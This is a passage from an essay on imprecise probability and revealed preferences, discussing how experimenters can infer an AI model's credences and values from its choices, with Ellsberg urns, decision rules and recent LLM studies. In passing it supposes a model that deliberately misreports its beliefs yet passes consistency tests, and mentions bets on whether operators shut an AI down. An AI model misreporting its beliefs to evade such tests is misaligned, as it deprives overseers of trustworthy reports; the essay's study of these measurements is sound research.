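Both comparisons in the table can mislead if a prize is worth more in some states than in others. For example, Dora's credence in rain is exactly 0.5. She values money linearly, but has settled only that a unit of it is worth from 9/16 to 3/2 times as much to her in wet weather as in dry weather.

At the low end, the rain ticket is worth 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36 in cash to Dora, and at the high end it is worth 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. She declines the same choices between the rain ticket and cash as Ana. She also declines the same choices between the rain ticket and the wheel ticket, because the wheel ticket pays in all weather and the rain ticket pays only when it is wet. She has no gap between a wheel ticket and cash, because the weather affects both equally. Dora therefore appears to have imprecise credences by every test so far, even though she has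 a single credence in rain of one half.

Dora's preferences satisfy the usual state-independence axioms, even though her value for money changes with the state. Zaffalon and Miranda treat an agent's probabilities and utilities as one joint distribution over states and prizes, and show that these axioms amount to making states and prizes statistically independent. Dora meets this requirement because the change in her value for money multiplies the value of every prize by the same factor, which affects her choices just as a change in credence would. Further bets on rain therefore could not distinguish the two.

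An experimenter can choose events that have no obvious bearing on what the prize is worth. One example is whether a word picked at random from a dictionary is a verb, since few people need money more when it is. For an AI agent, this would rule out using computing time as the prize in bets on whether its operators will shut it down.

### Options that no probability could rank

Suppose a model declines the earlier choice between two more people learning to read and two more reaching the age of sixty. The outcome of each option is certain. The expected utility of an option that is certain to produce x is u(x) whatever the probabilities are, so every probability function in a representor gives the same comparison, and the gap can only come from the utilities. The model's refusal is therefore no evidence about any of its credences.

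*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) discusses choices between incommensurable options, where neither option is better and they are not equally good either. The standard example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. On a minority view, called epistemicism, one option is better and the student merely does not know which. In that case his indecision might reflect his credences after all, but only those about the moral question.

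Wang claims that current AI agents cannot recognise hard choices, because their designers build them as optimisers. The usual method gives each objective a weight and adds up the results. The planning software of a self-driving car, for example, combines safety, comfort and progress into one score and takes the path with the best score. Since every option gets a single number, any two can be ranked, and the agent's preferences are complete by design. The main alternative lists the Pareto-optimal options, those for which any alternative that does better on one objective does worse on another. This does not identify hard choices either, since two options can both be on the list when one is clearly better overall, or when they are exactly equal.

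Wang's tentative remedy is to give the agent several reward models with slightly different weights and let it form a preference only when they all agree. Like Ben, such an agent would decline choices even if it knew every relevant probability exactly, and someone who saw only that it had declined could easily mistake this for imprecise credence.

Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers applies less clearly to language models. When a model recommends Lisbon over Barcelona, Wang thinks it is only playing the part of someone who chooses. It is not trying to enjoy a holiday itself. Training a model to maximise a single reward also does not guarantee that it will rank its own options on a single scale.

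Wang's further claim that choices alone can never clearly distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones seems too strong. Slightly improving one option can distinguish a missing ranking from indifference, and stating the chances can remove uncertainty about outcomes. Wang is right about the cases those tests miss, such as Dora's. Wang is also right about the measures of randomness that engineers tend to use, because a model that picks each of two options half the time may be uncertain, indifferent or unable to compare them.

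### Recovering a model's values from its stated probabilities

To infer a model's values from its decisions, researchers have to assume something about its beliefs, because the same decision fits different values if the beliefs differ. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reuse the four medical tasks on which they had compared models' stated probabilities with the models' decisions. They again ask for the probability p of the disease and for the decision in separate conversations, and they count an answer of "cannot decide" as deferring.

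They then look for the costs that best explain the decisions. Diagnosing a healthy patient costs c_FP, clearing a sick one costs c_FN, and deferring costs c_defer whatever the truth is. The expected costs of the three actions are therefore

(1 − p)c_FP, p·c_FN and c_defer.

In the fitted model, an AI is more likely to choose an action the lower its expected cost, with some randomness. Fitting recovers only the ratios between the costs. Asking an AI for these ratios directly is no substitute for fitting them. The ratios that AIs stated for the task in general matched 24% to 58% of their decisions, depending on the AI, while the fitted ratios matched 61% to 82%.

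This method assumes that the model's credence is sharp. The prompt requires one number for "Yes" and one for "No", and the analysis treats deferring as an action with its own loss, so the method cannot detect a gap in the model's preferences. Any imprecision in the model's beliefs changes the estimate of its values instead. Suppose either kind of error has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of 0.4. An agent with a sharp credence defers when that credence is between 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose the agent's credences extend 0.1 either side of the number it reports, and it defers unless all of them favour the same diagnosis over deferring. It then defers whenever the reported number is between 0.3 and 0.7. An analyst who treated that number as a sharp credence would conclude that deferring has a loss of only 0.3 for this agent.

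Yamin and colleagues check whether errors in the probabilities matter. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports per patient changed it by less than 2%. These checks apply to a model that has a single credence but reports it inaccurately. Random errors largely cancel out over many patients, whereas a spread of credences would make the model defer more often overall.

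One of their results looks like a stated-chances test. When the decision prompt included each model's own probability, taken from the other conversation, the models deferred less. The fitted costs also matched more of their decisions, 100% rather than 75% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 85% rather than 61% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating a probability changes the model's effective preferences, so that it acts as if deferring had become more costly. But Ana would behave in much the same way. If the clinical details left the model with a range of credences, a stated number would replace the range and remove a reason to defer. The prompt also describes the probability as one that "has been estimated", which may simply cue a model to decide.

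Fixing the values in the prompt might help to choose between these readings. If a model adopted the costs it was given, any deferrals beyond what those costs justified would point to its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues gave the models explicit costs, and the fitted ratios usually moved towards them but often fell short or went too far. The ratios moved the wrong way in one of eight settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and more often for DeepSeek R1. Because these fitted ratios again treat the stated probabilities as sharp, a model that seems to have ignored its instructions about costs may have followed them with imprecise credences.

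## How a set of probabilities leads to choices and refusals

When a bet is favorable under some probability functions in a representor but unfavorable under others, an interpreter also needs a decision rule to determine which options are permissible. Depending on the rule, the same set of probabilities can make declining the bet compulsory, optional or forbidden.

### Five rules and three bets

Suppose an AI's credences in rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, and it can take one of three bets or none. The payoffs are in units of utility.

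| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility at 0.3 | Expected utility at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet A | 6 | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| Bet B | −5 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Bet C | 7 | −8 | −3.5 | 1 |

Each option's expected utility is linear in the probability, so the last two columns contain its lowest and highest values.

Bewley's rule favours the status quo, which here is not betting. The agent leaves the status quo only for an option that has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Each bet has negative expected utility at one end of the range, so the agent does not bet.

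Under Γ-maximin (Γ is a traditional label for the set of probabilities), the agent picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. That lowest value is 0 for not betting and −1, −1 and −3.5 for the bets, so the agent again does not bet.

Interval dominance excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. The rule uses only these two numbers for each option, and researchers have used it with a language model. Even bet C has a highest expected utility of 1, and no option has a lowest expected utility above 1, so all four options are permissible.

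Maximality excludes an option if some single rival has a higher expected utility on every member of the set. Bet A's expected utility exceeds bet C's by 2.5 at one end of the probability range and by 1 at the other, so C is excluded, even though the two bets' ranges of expected utility overlap. A, B and not betting all remain, because no single rival beats any of them on every member of the set.

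E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on the whole menu under at least one probability in the set. B has the highest expected value under probabilities below 0.45, and A does under probabilities above 0.45. At 0.45, both bets are worth 0.5. Not betting doesn't have the highest expected value under any probability in the set, so the agent must take A or B.

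| Rule | Permissible options | Declining to bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley's rule | No bet | Required |
| Γ-maximin | No bet | Required |
| Interval dominance | No bet, A, B, C | Optional |
| Maximality | No bet, A, B | Optional |
| E-admissibility | A, B | Forbidden |

*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares four of these rules on six options involving a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance leaves five options, maximality four, E-admissibility three and Γ-maximin one. Troffaes also points out that under the first three rules, fewer options are permissible as the set of probabilities shrinks. Γ-maximin usually picks a single option even when the agent knows nothing, so definite choices by an agent that follows it are not evidence of definite beliefs.

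Bewley's rule and Γ-maximin agree in the table, but they lead to different choices if the AI starts out holding bet B. Under Bewley's rule, the AI keeps B because B is worth 2 at probability 0.3, more than any other option at that probability. Under Γ-maximin, it gives B up because B could be worth −1. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two rules by changing what the AI starts with. A software agent often has a natural status quo, such as leaving a file as it is, but the status quo is less clear when someone asks a chatbot a one-off question.

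E-admissibility forbids declining here only because both A and B are available. If A were the only bet, declining would be permissible, since A has negative expected utility for members below 0.4. With both available, the AI can toss a fair coin to choose between them, which has an expected utility of 0.5 whether or not it rains and so is better than declining. Taking both bets would bring 1 for certain, which becomes important when someone offers them in sequence. If the experimenter lists the coin toss as an option, all five rules rule out declining, so an AI with these credences and values that still declined would not be following any of them.

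Declining a bet is also different from declining to choose. Not betting is an option with a known payoff, but none of the rules predicts when an agent will reply that it can't decide. Language models seem reluctant to give this reply, so it is risky to assume that an AI will give it whenever several options are permissible and it has no ranking of them. In one task in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a partial ranking and compare two bundles of goods that it leaves unranked. In a follow-up that put the ranking into ordinary language, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", though they got every matching comparison right when the ranking did settle it. The models were reasoning about preferences in a prompt, not their own. Still, if a model overlooks a gap in a ranking it has just read, its failure to report gaps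 in its own preferences is weak evidence that it has none.

### What larger menus reveal

Maximality compares options two at a time, while E-admissibility compares all the options on the menu at once. In the table, E-admissibility therefore excludes not betting, although neither A nor B has higher expected utility than not betting under every member of the set.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* builds a general theory on this difference. A choice function takes any menu of options and returns the admissible ones. It is coherent if there is a fixed set of probability-utility pairs such that an option is admissible exactly when it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one pair in the set. When all the pairs share one utility function and their probabilities form a convex set, this rule is E-admissibility.

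Choices from larger menus can distinguish sets of probabilities that pairwise choices cannot. For example, suppose one committee has two members, who give rain probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and a second committee also has a third member, who gives 0.5. Each committee can choose among three tickets with the same prize: one pays if it rains, one pays if it stays dry, and one has a 55% chance of paying on a roulette wheel.

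| Probability of rain | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Wheel ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.55** |
| 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The wheel ticket is best only for the member at 0.5, so only the larger committee may choose it. If we offer the tickets two at a time, the committees behave alike, because each ticket in every pair is best for at least one member of each committee.

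Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices on some menu, whether or not the sets are convex. They prove this by constructing, for any probability function, a menu whose options all tie according to that function. An agent finds every option on that menu admissible if and only if its set of probabilities contains the function.

This makes it possible to represent some beliefs that convex sets distort. Suppose one member of a set assigns each of two events a probability of 0.2, another assigns each 0.8, and both treat the events as independent. Their average assigns each event 0.5 but assigns both together 0.34, not the 0.25 that independence requires. Someone with these average probabilities would pay to learn about one event before betting on the other. A theory that requires convex sets must include this average, but Seidenfeld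 and colleagues can leave it out.

The theorem is harder to apply to an AI because it concerns every option the agent finds admissible, and a single pick reveals only one of them. If an AI never picks the wheel ticket in a hundred trials, it may find the ticket inadmissible, or it may find all three admissible and habitually pick one of the others. The inference also depends on the decision rule. Under maximality, both committees may choose the wheel ticket from the full menu, so the AI's choices would not show which committee describes it.

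### The small-improvement test

Adding a penny to the rain ticket in the earlier example was a small-improvement test. If an AI has no preference between A and B, and still has none between B and a slightly better version of A (A+), it was not indifferent between A and B.

The size of the improvement needed to produce a ranking can also help us measure the width of an AI's range of credences. An AI with credences in rain from 0.3 to 0.6 has no ranking of the rain ticket and 0.45 in cash. If we add 0.01 to the ticket's payout whether or not it rains, its expected value runs from 0.31 to 0.61, so the AI still has no ranking. For the ticket to have the higher expected value under every probability in the set, we would have to add more than 0.15 to its payout. For the cash to be worth more under every probability, we would have to add more than 0.15 to the cash. These two amounts add up to 0.3,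 the width of the range. A gap in the AI's values could produce the same result, so we would also need the comparisons with wheel tickets from the previous section.

The test works only if the AI can say that it has no ranking of the options, which many experiments do not allow. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for completeness by asking them to compare two options in both orders. The prompt allows only the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent", so a model without a ranking has no accurate answer.

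An answer of "Indifferent" does not always mean indifference either. In one example from Tak and colleagues, the model Qwen3-8B was offered $20 or $30 and picked the $30, although its written reasoning had just concluded that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't choose. When prompted to pretend to be angry, it answered "Indifferent", reasoning that anger would make it stop caring about the choice. An interpreter who took that answer at face value would conclude that an extra $10 made no difference to the model, when it was only pretending to be angry.

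Suppose that under forced choice the AI picks A over B, and later picks B over A+, which is better than A. If it never picks an option when it prefers the alternative, these two picks are incompatible with complete and transitive preferences. With such preferences, the first pick implies that A is at least as good as B, so A+ must be better than B, and the AI should not have picked B over A+.

But an AI with a gap need not make these two picks. It might pick cash whenever it has no ranking, and would then look just like an AI that prefers cash. Forced choice can therefore provide evidence that an AI's preferences are incomplete, but cannot establish that they are complete.

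Even the telling pattern has other explanations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that moving an option to another position in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it. Adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two can also change how strongly the model prefers one of them. These effects alter choices only when the model is close to indifferent, which is where the small-improvement test operates. An experimenter can vary the order, repeat the questions, and also run the test on a wheel ticket with a stated chance of 45%. If a small improvement reliably decides the choice with the wheel ticket but not with the rain ticket, general unsteadiness is a less likely explanation.

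### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known behavioural sign of imprecise credences comes from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and four bets on its colour offer the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
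| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. Someone who maximises expected utility with sharp credences cannot have both preferences. The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue. Bets III and IV both win on yellow, so the second requires blue to be more probable than red. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, because people avoid the bets whose probabilities they do not know.

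Of the five rules, only Γ-maximin predicts the pattern without further assumptions. It ranks bet I above bet II because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for I and 0 for II, and it ranks bet IV above bet III because the lowest probability is 2/3 for IV and 1/3 for III. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit the pattern, but they also permit the opposite choices. Bewley's rule predicts the pattern only if the bets with known probabilities are the status quo.

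The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Katie Steele with the point that these choices cannot come from a sharp credence that the agent has but fails to introspect. Such a credence would have to make both choices best, and no single probability function does. This would help an interpreter distinguish imprecise belief from poor self-knowledge, but the argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility on its true credence.

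Ellsberg's pattern and the small-improvement test detect different kinds of agent. Γ-maximin gives every option a single value, its worst expected utility, so an agent that follows it has complete preferences but violates independence. With credences in rain from 0.3 to 0.6, such an agent values the rain ticket at 0.3, so it is indifferent between the ticket and 0.3 in cash, and any improvement to either decides its choice. Someone who looked only for gaps in this agent's preferences would miss its imprecise credences.

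### Explanations without imprecise belief

An agent with sharp credences can show Ellsberg's pattern if it evaluates uncertainty in an unusual way. In the smooth ambiguity model of the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible compositions of an urn and dislikes bets whose expected value varies between them. Suppose an agent thinks an urn is equally likely to contain only red balls or only black ones, so its credence in drawing red is 0.5. If it takes the square root of the expected value under each composition before averaging, a bet on red scores (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5. The same bet on an urn known to be half red scores √0.5, or about 0.71, so the agent avoids the unknown urn even though all its credences are sharp.

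The psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth, quoted in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), describe people in similar terms. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in an urn of unknown composition, which suggests a best estimate of one half for each color, but they have little confidence in that estimate.

Suspicion may also explain ambiguity aversion. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet may know something about the odds or be able to change them. In most urn experiments, someone else does know the composition. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* reports an experiment that removed this difference in information but left the probabilities unknown, and the subjects then favoured the ambiguous bet. This is strong evidence that at least some ambiguity aversion in people does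 not come from imprecise credences.

People also avoid ambiguous bets when every decision rule above recommends them. For example, suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the colours match. If the share of red balls is q, the chance of winning is q² + (1 − q)², which is never below one half and usually above it. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), an experiment with 708 Americans, about half preferred a bet with a known chance of winning to an ambiguous bet whose chance was higher even in the worst case. Pessimism about the unknown probability therefore cannot explain their choice, and they seem to dislike ambiguity itself.

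### Ellsberg tests on language models

Tak and colleagues gave a two-urn version to small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified proportion. The models had to choose an urn. Drawing a red ball from it won a prize, such as $30, and drawing a black one won nothing. The experimenters varied the prize and randomised the order of the options.

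Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The two exceptions were the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. Olmo3-7B mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem neutral. Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic and varied a good deal depending on whether it reasoned before answering.

These results do not show that the models have imprecise credences, because red was always the winning color. A model with a sharp credence of 0.49 that a ball from the unknown urn will be red should choose the known urn every time. To reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, a model must also choose the known urn when black wins, and Tak and colleagues do not report such a test. A model with a sharp credence of 0.5 could also choose the known urn, since the bets would be equally good and the prompt did not allow it to express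 indifference.

We can infer little from the near-unanimity about how strong the aversion is, because Tak and colleagues had the models output the most probable token at every step. A slight leaning towards the known urn could therefore produce the same result as a strong one. The leaning was also easy to change. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn less often, as sad people do, when they added a direction associated with sadness to its internal activity, but slightly more often when they told it in the prompt to act sad.

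A model may also have learned how people answer such questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, the newest from 2024. Their six questions about preferences included Ellsberg's problem. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers across these six questions together, but more rational answers to questions about probability and evidence. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is partly responsible for the human-like preferences. If so, a model could show ambiguity aversion because people prefer answers that show it, whatever the model's own credences are.

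*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner 2026), a more recent study that also uses Ellsberg-style urns, estimates how reliably GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the option with the highest expected utility. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* compares GPT-4o's choices between the urn gambles at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The statistical model assumes a single probability function, so it cannot test for ambiguity aversion, as Helzner acknowledges. Levi's theory is also outside its scope, because E-admissibility does not give each option a single value. If an AI had imprecise credences, the analysis would have to attribute its departures from expected utility maximization to unreliability or to an odd sharp credence.

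The experiment by Tak and colleagues would be much more informative if black were the winning colour in half of the trials and if the prize were raised for the unknown urn alone. If the known urn pays $30, a model with a sharp credence of 0.5 in each colour should switch to the unknown urn at $31. A model that follows Γ-maximin and whose lowest probability for each colour is 0.3 should stay with the known urn until the prize for the unknown urn passes $50. A model that stayed with the known urn however large the other prize became might have a lowest probability of zero, or it might have learned that the known urn is the expected answer.

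## What a finite record of choices can settle

Suppose an AI has a sharp credence in rain, values money linearly and always takes the option with the higher expected utility. It buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for $0.30, so its credence is at least 0.30. It then sells the ticket for $0.70, so its credence is at most 0.70. The two trades are consistent with any credence from 0.30 to 0.70.

### Halving the range

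An observer who wants to know more should offer the ticket at the midpoint, 0.50. If the AI buys, its credence is at least 0.50, and if it passes, its credence is at most 0.50. Either answer halves the range, so a range of width w shrinks to w/2ⁿ after n such questions. Starting from the interval 0 to 1, seven questions leave a width of 1/128, or slightly less than 0.008. The observer who began with trades at 0.30 and 0.70 has a width of 0.40 left and needs six more questions to get below 1/128. That makes eight questions, one more than necessary, because the first two prices did not halve the range.

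No other series of yes-or-no questions can guarantee faster narrowing. Seven answers can produce only 128 different records, so they divide the interval into at most 128 pieces, and at least one piece must be at least 1/128 wide. Fixing the prices in advance is much slower, because seven prices divide the interval into only eight pieces. Even with evenly spaced prices, the observer is left with a range 1/8 wide.

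### The identified set

The identified set contains all the credences compatible with the choices observed so far. After the first two trades, it runs from 0.30 to 0.70. This range describes what the observer knows about the AI's credence, which is a single number throughout this example.

The term "partially identified" comes from econometrics. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, applies it to a quantity when the data and the assumptions confine it to a set smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point. For most of the twentieth century, researchers, with scattered exceptions, treated identification as all or nothing and added assumptions until they got a single number. Systematic work on partial identification began with Manski's papers around 1990. Under his Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less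 credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

Manski also distinguishes partial identification from statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows. Suppose 20% of the people in a survey don't answer and 60% of the rest say yes, so 48% of the sample said yes. If nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, the true share of yeses could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, and surveying a million more people with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

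The same thing happens with credences. Suppose an observer has established that an AI's credence in A is exactly 0.6 and its credence in B is exactly 0.7. What is its credence in "A and B"? There are four possible cases, and we can write q₁ for the probability that both are true, q₂ for A alone, q₃ for B alone and q₄ for neither. None of these can be negative, and

q₁ + q₂ = 0.6, q₁ + q₃ = 0.7 and q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = 1.

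Then q₂ = 0.6 − q₁ and q₄ = q₁ − 0.3. Neither can be negative, so q₁, the credence in "A and B", is at least 0.3 and at most 0.6. Every value in that range is possible.

Some probabilities involving A and B are even less constrained. *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) works through the event that two propositions are either both true or both false. With the numbers above, its probability is q₁ + q₄ = 2q₁ − 0.3, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9.

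With more propositions, a computer can find the limits by linear programming, which makes a weighted sum as small or as large as possible subject to linear constraints. Let q(s) be the credence in state s, and let e(s) be 1 in the states where the event of interest happens and 0 elsewhere. If the AI accepts bet k, which changes its utility by xₖ(s) in state s, then the expected gain from the bet cannot be negative. The programme is therefore to

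minimise, and then maximise, Σ e(s)q(s)

subject to q(s) ≥ 0 for every s, Σ q(s) = 1, and Σ xₖ(s)q(s) ≥ 0 for every accepted bet k.

The functions q that meet the constraints form the identified set for the AI's credences as a whole. The two solutions are the limits on its credence in the event of interest. If the bets had shown only that the credence in A was between 0.55 and 0.65 and the credence in B between 0.65 and 0.75, the limits for "A and B" would be 0.20 and 0.65.

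The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called the underlying result the fundamental theorem of probability. *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates* (2021) presents it as his main contribution to a problem that the logician George Boole posed in the nineteenth century. The programme can become very large because 30 logically unrelated propositions have more than a billion combinations of truth values.

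De Finetti's theorem gives the limits for the new probability, but *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) notes that he does not say how to choose a value within them. An observer who assumed that the AI treats A and B as independent would get a single value, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. But that value would come from the assumption, and the AI may well think A and B have a common cause.

### Theorems for finite records

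Savage's theorem requires preferences over infinitely many acts. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes evaluating language models with theorems that need only a finite record of choices. Each theorem gives a test that a record passes if and only if some rational agent of a certain kind could have produced it. A record that passes therefore cannot fail any other test of the same kind of rationality.

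Under de Finetti's coherence theorem, the probabilities a model gives to a finite list of events fit some probability function if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets at those probabilities that loses the model money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives A 0.6, B 0.7 and "A and B" only 0.25, and a ticket on an event pays 1 if the event happens. A trader can sell the model tickets on A and on B for a total of 1.30 and buy a ticket on "A and B" from it for 0.25, which leaves the trader with 1.05. The trader then owes a net 1 if A or B or both happen, and nothing otherwise, so the trader gains at least 0.05.

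Andrews suggests measuring incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, which another linear programme can find. Here it is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Lowering the first two probabilities and raising the third by this amount each is also the smallest change that would make them coherent.

A model can pass the test whether it gives "A and B" a probability of 0.35 or 0.55. Passing also doesn't show whether a model acts on the probabilities it reports.

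Afriat's theorem concerns values and applies to purchases made at different prices and budgets. Suppose an AI shopping assistant has 10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost 1 and pears 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When apples cost 2 and pears 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8, so the assistant chose each basket when it could have bought the other for less. No utility function that always values more fruit above less can explain both purchases. Afriat proved that if a record has no cycles of this kind, including longer ones, some utility function explains it.

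Andrews describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, budgets to allocate in four areas. Its average score was above 0.997 on a consistency index where 1 is the best possible score and the fruit purchases would score 0.8. But each task involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had limited room to be inconsistent.

Echenique and Saito's theorem provides a test of beliefs and values together. In our example, the AI divides a budget between tickets that pay 1 if it rains and tickets that pay 1 if it stays dry, and the observer varies the prices and the budget. The purchases pass the test if one probability function and one concave utility function explain them all. Concave means that extra money never becomes more valuable as the AI gets richer.

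As *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains, the test relies on the idea that such an agent buys more of one ticket than the other only if it thinks that ticket is more likely to pay or the ticket is cheaper. Suppose rain tickets cost 0.6 and dry tickets 0.4, and the AI spends 100 on 110 rain tickets and 85 dry ones. It has bought more of the more expensive ticket, so its credence in rain must be at least 0.6. Later, both tickets cost 0.5, and it spends 40 on 30 rain tickets and 50 dry ones, so its credence in rain must be at most 0.5. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the first bundle would have cost 97.5 on the second occasion, far more than the AI's budget of 40. But they fail Echenique and Saito's test, because no single credence fits both purchases.

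People often fail this test too. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019), most subjects' choices fitted some utility function. Subjects responded to prices in the right direction, but not strongly enough to fit subjective expected utility. A model in which subjects hold a set of probabilities and follow Γ-maximin explained their choices no better. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no test of this kind on language models.

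### Why many beliefs and utilities still fit

If a record of choices passes Echenique and Saito's test, at least one pair of a belief and a utility function fits it, and usually many do.

| Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 50 |

An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and logarithmic utility would buy these amounts. But they are also optimal for an agent with a credence of 0.9 that values each unit of money up to 50 nine times as much as each unit after that. On the first occasion, this second agent would have 40 in dry weather and 60 in rain, so an extra unit is worth nine times as much to it in dry weather. But it thinks rain is nine times as likely, so the two cancel out. On the second occasion, it buys 50 of each because each unit below 50 is worth so much more to it than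 each unit above.

Any credence from about 0.55 up to, but not including, 1 fits the two purchases with some concave utility function. If we assume that the slope of utility doesn't change suddenly at 50, the identified set shrinks to 0.6, because an extra unit is then worth the same in both kinds of weather and only the odds can explain the prices. But the two purchases are no evidence for that assumption. An observer might still prefer the logarithmic explanation because it is simpler. Manski rejects using simplicity to choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and sees no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

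The theorem also assumes that money is worth the same whether or not it rains. Andrews mentions a version without this assumption, in which every credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits any record that passes. As with Dora earlier, the value of money in rain can offset any change in the probability of rain, so more purchases of the same kind cannot narrow the range of credences.

### Testing a stated belief without knowing the utility

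Another approach is to ask the AI for its credence and test whether its decisions fit the answer. Yamin and colleagues did this in the first of their medical experiments, described earlier. They gave GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout 200 cases in each of four areas: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They repeated each question five times.

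One of their tests, for conditional independence, checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. For example, among patients to whom the model gives a 40% probability of disease, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than those it clears.

Every model failed this test in every area, but by very different amounts. For heart disease, using a model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict who was ill reduced the squared error by 10% to 22%, depending on the model. For fever, the average reduction was 2%. For diabetes, Llama's decisions reduced the error by about 30%, and the other three models' decisions by less than 1%.

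Noise may account for part of this failure. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probabilities for the same patient had an average standard deviation of about 0.1. If each report is a noisy reading of a stable belief, a decision made in a separate conversation gives a second reading, which adds information even if the model acts only on that belief.

The other test is for monotonicity. For each action a, let d(a) be how much better a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. It is high for diagnosing the disease and low for ruling it out. As the stated probability rises, a model that acts on it should shift towards actions with higher d, so the average d of its decisions should never fall. The experimenters don't know d, but they can sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and use a linear programme to look for values of d that make the average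 rise from group to group.

Nine of the sixteen combinations of model and area showed clear evidence of a rise. In six others the results were compatible with no steady rise, and the one clear violation was in Llama's decisions about fever. The test is lenient because it leaves the utilities open. Even a model that ruled out the disease more often as it thought the disease more probable would pass, because its decisions would suit someone who wanted the diagnoses to be wrong.

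Yamin and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about utility, one can test nothing beyond these two conditions from such data. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could still satisfy both.

Their experiment also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, a model's probability of disease before it is given the patient's age should equal the average of its probabilities for each age group, weighted by the probability it assigns to each group. The models generally departed from this rule by more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So even if a model's decisions fit each probability it states, those probabilities may not form a single probability function.

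### Asking the same question many times

Halving the range assumes that the AI never makes a mistake. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may buy the ticket at 0.50 in one conversation and pass in the next. If its credence is 0.48 but it buys at 0.50, an observer who trusts that answer will search only above 0.50 from then on and miss the true value.

Repeating each question in a fresh conversation solves this problem, since the model cannot remember its earlier answers as a person would. The repeated answers also provide information that a perfectly consistent agent's would not. Suppose the AI buys the ticket 80% of the time at 0.40 and 35% of the time at 0.50. A common statistical model of choice, the logit model, assumes that the logarithm of the odds of buying is proportional to the expected gain. It is about 1.39 at the lower price and −0.62 at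 the higher one, so it crosses zero at about 0.47, the estimate of the AI's credence. Two prices are enough because the frequencies show how far each price is from the crossing point. For single-token answers, an observer with access to the network can skip the sampling and read the odds directly, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does.

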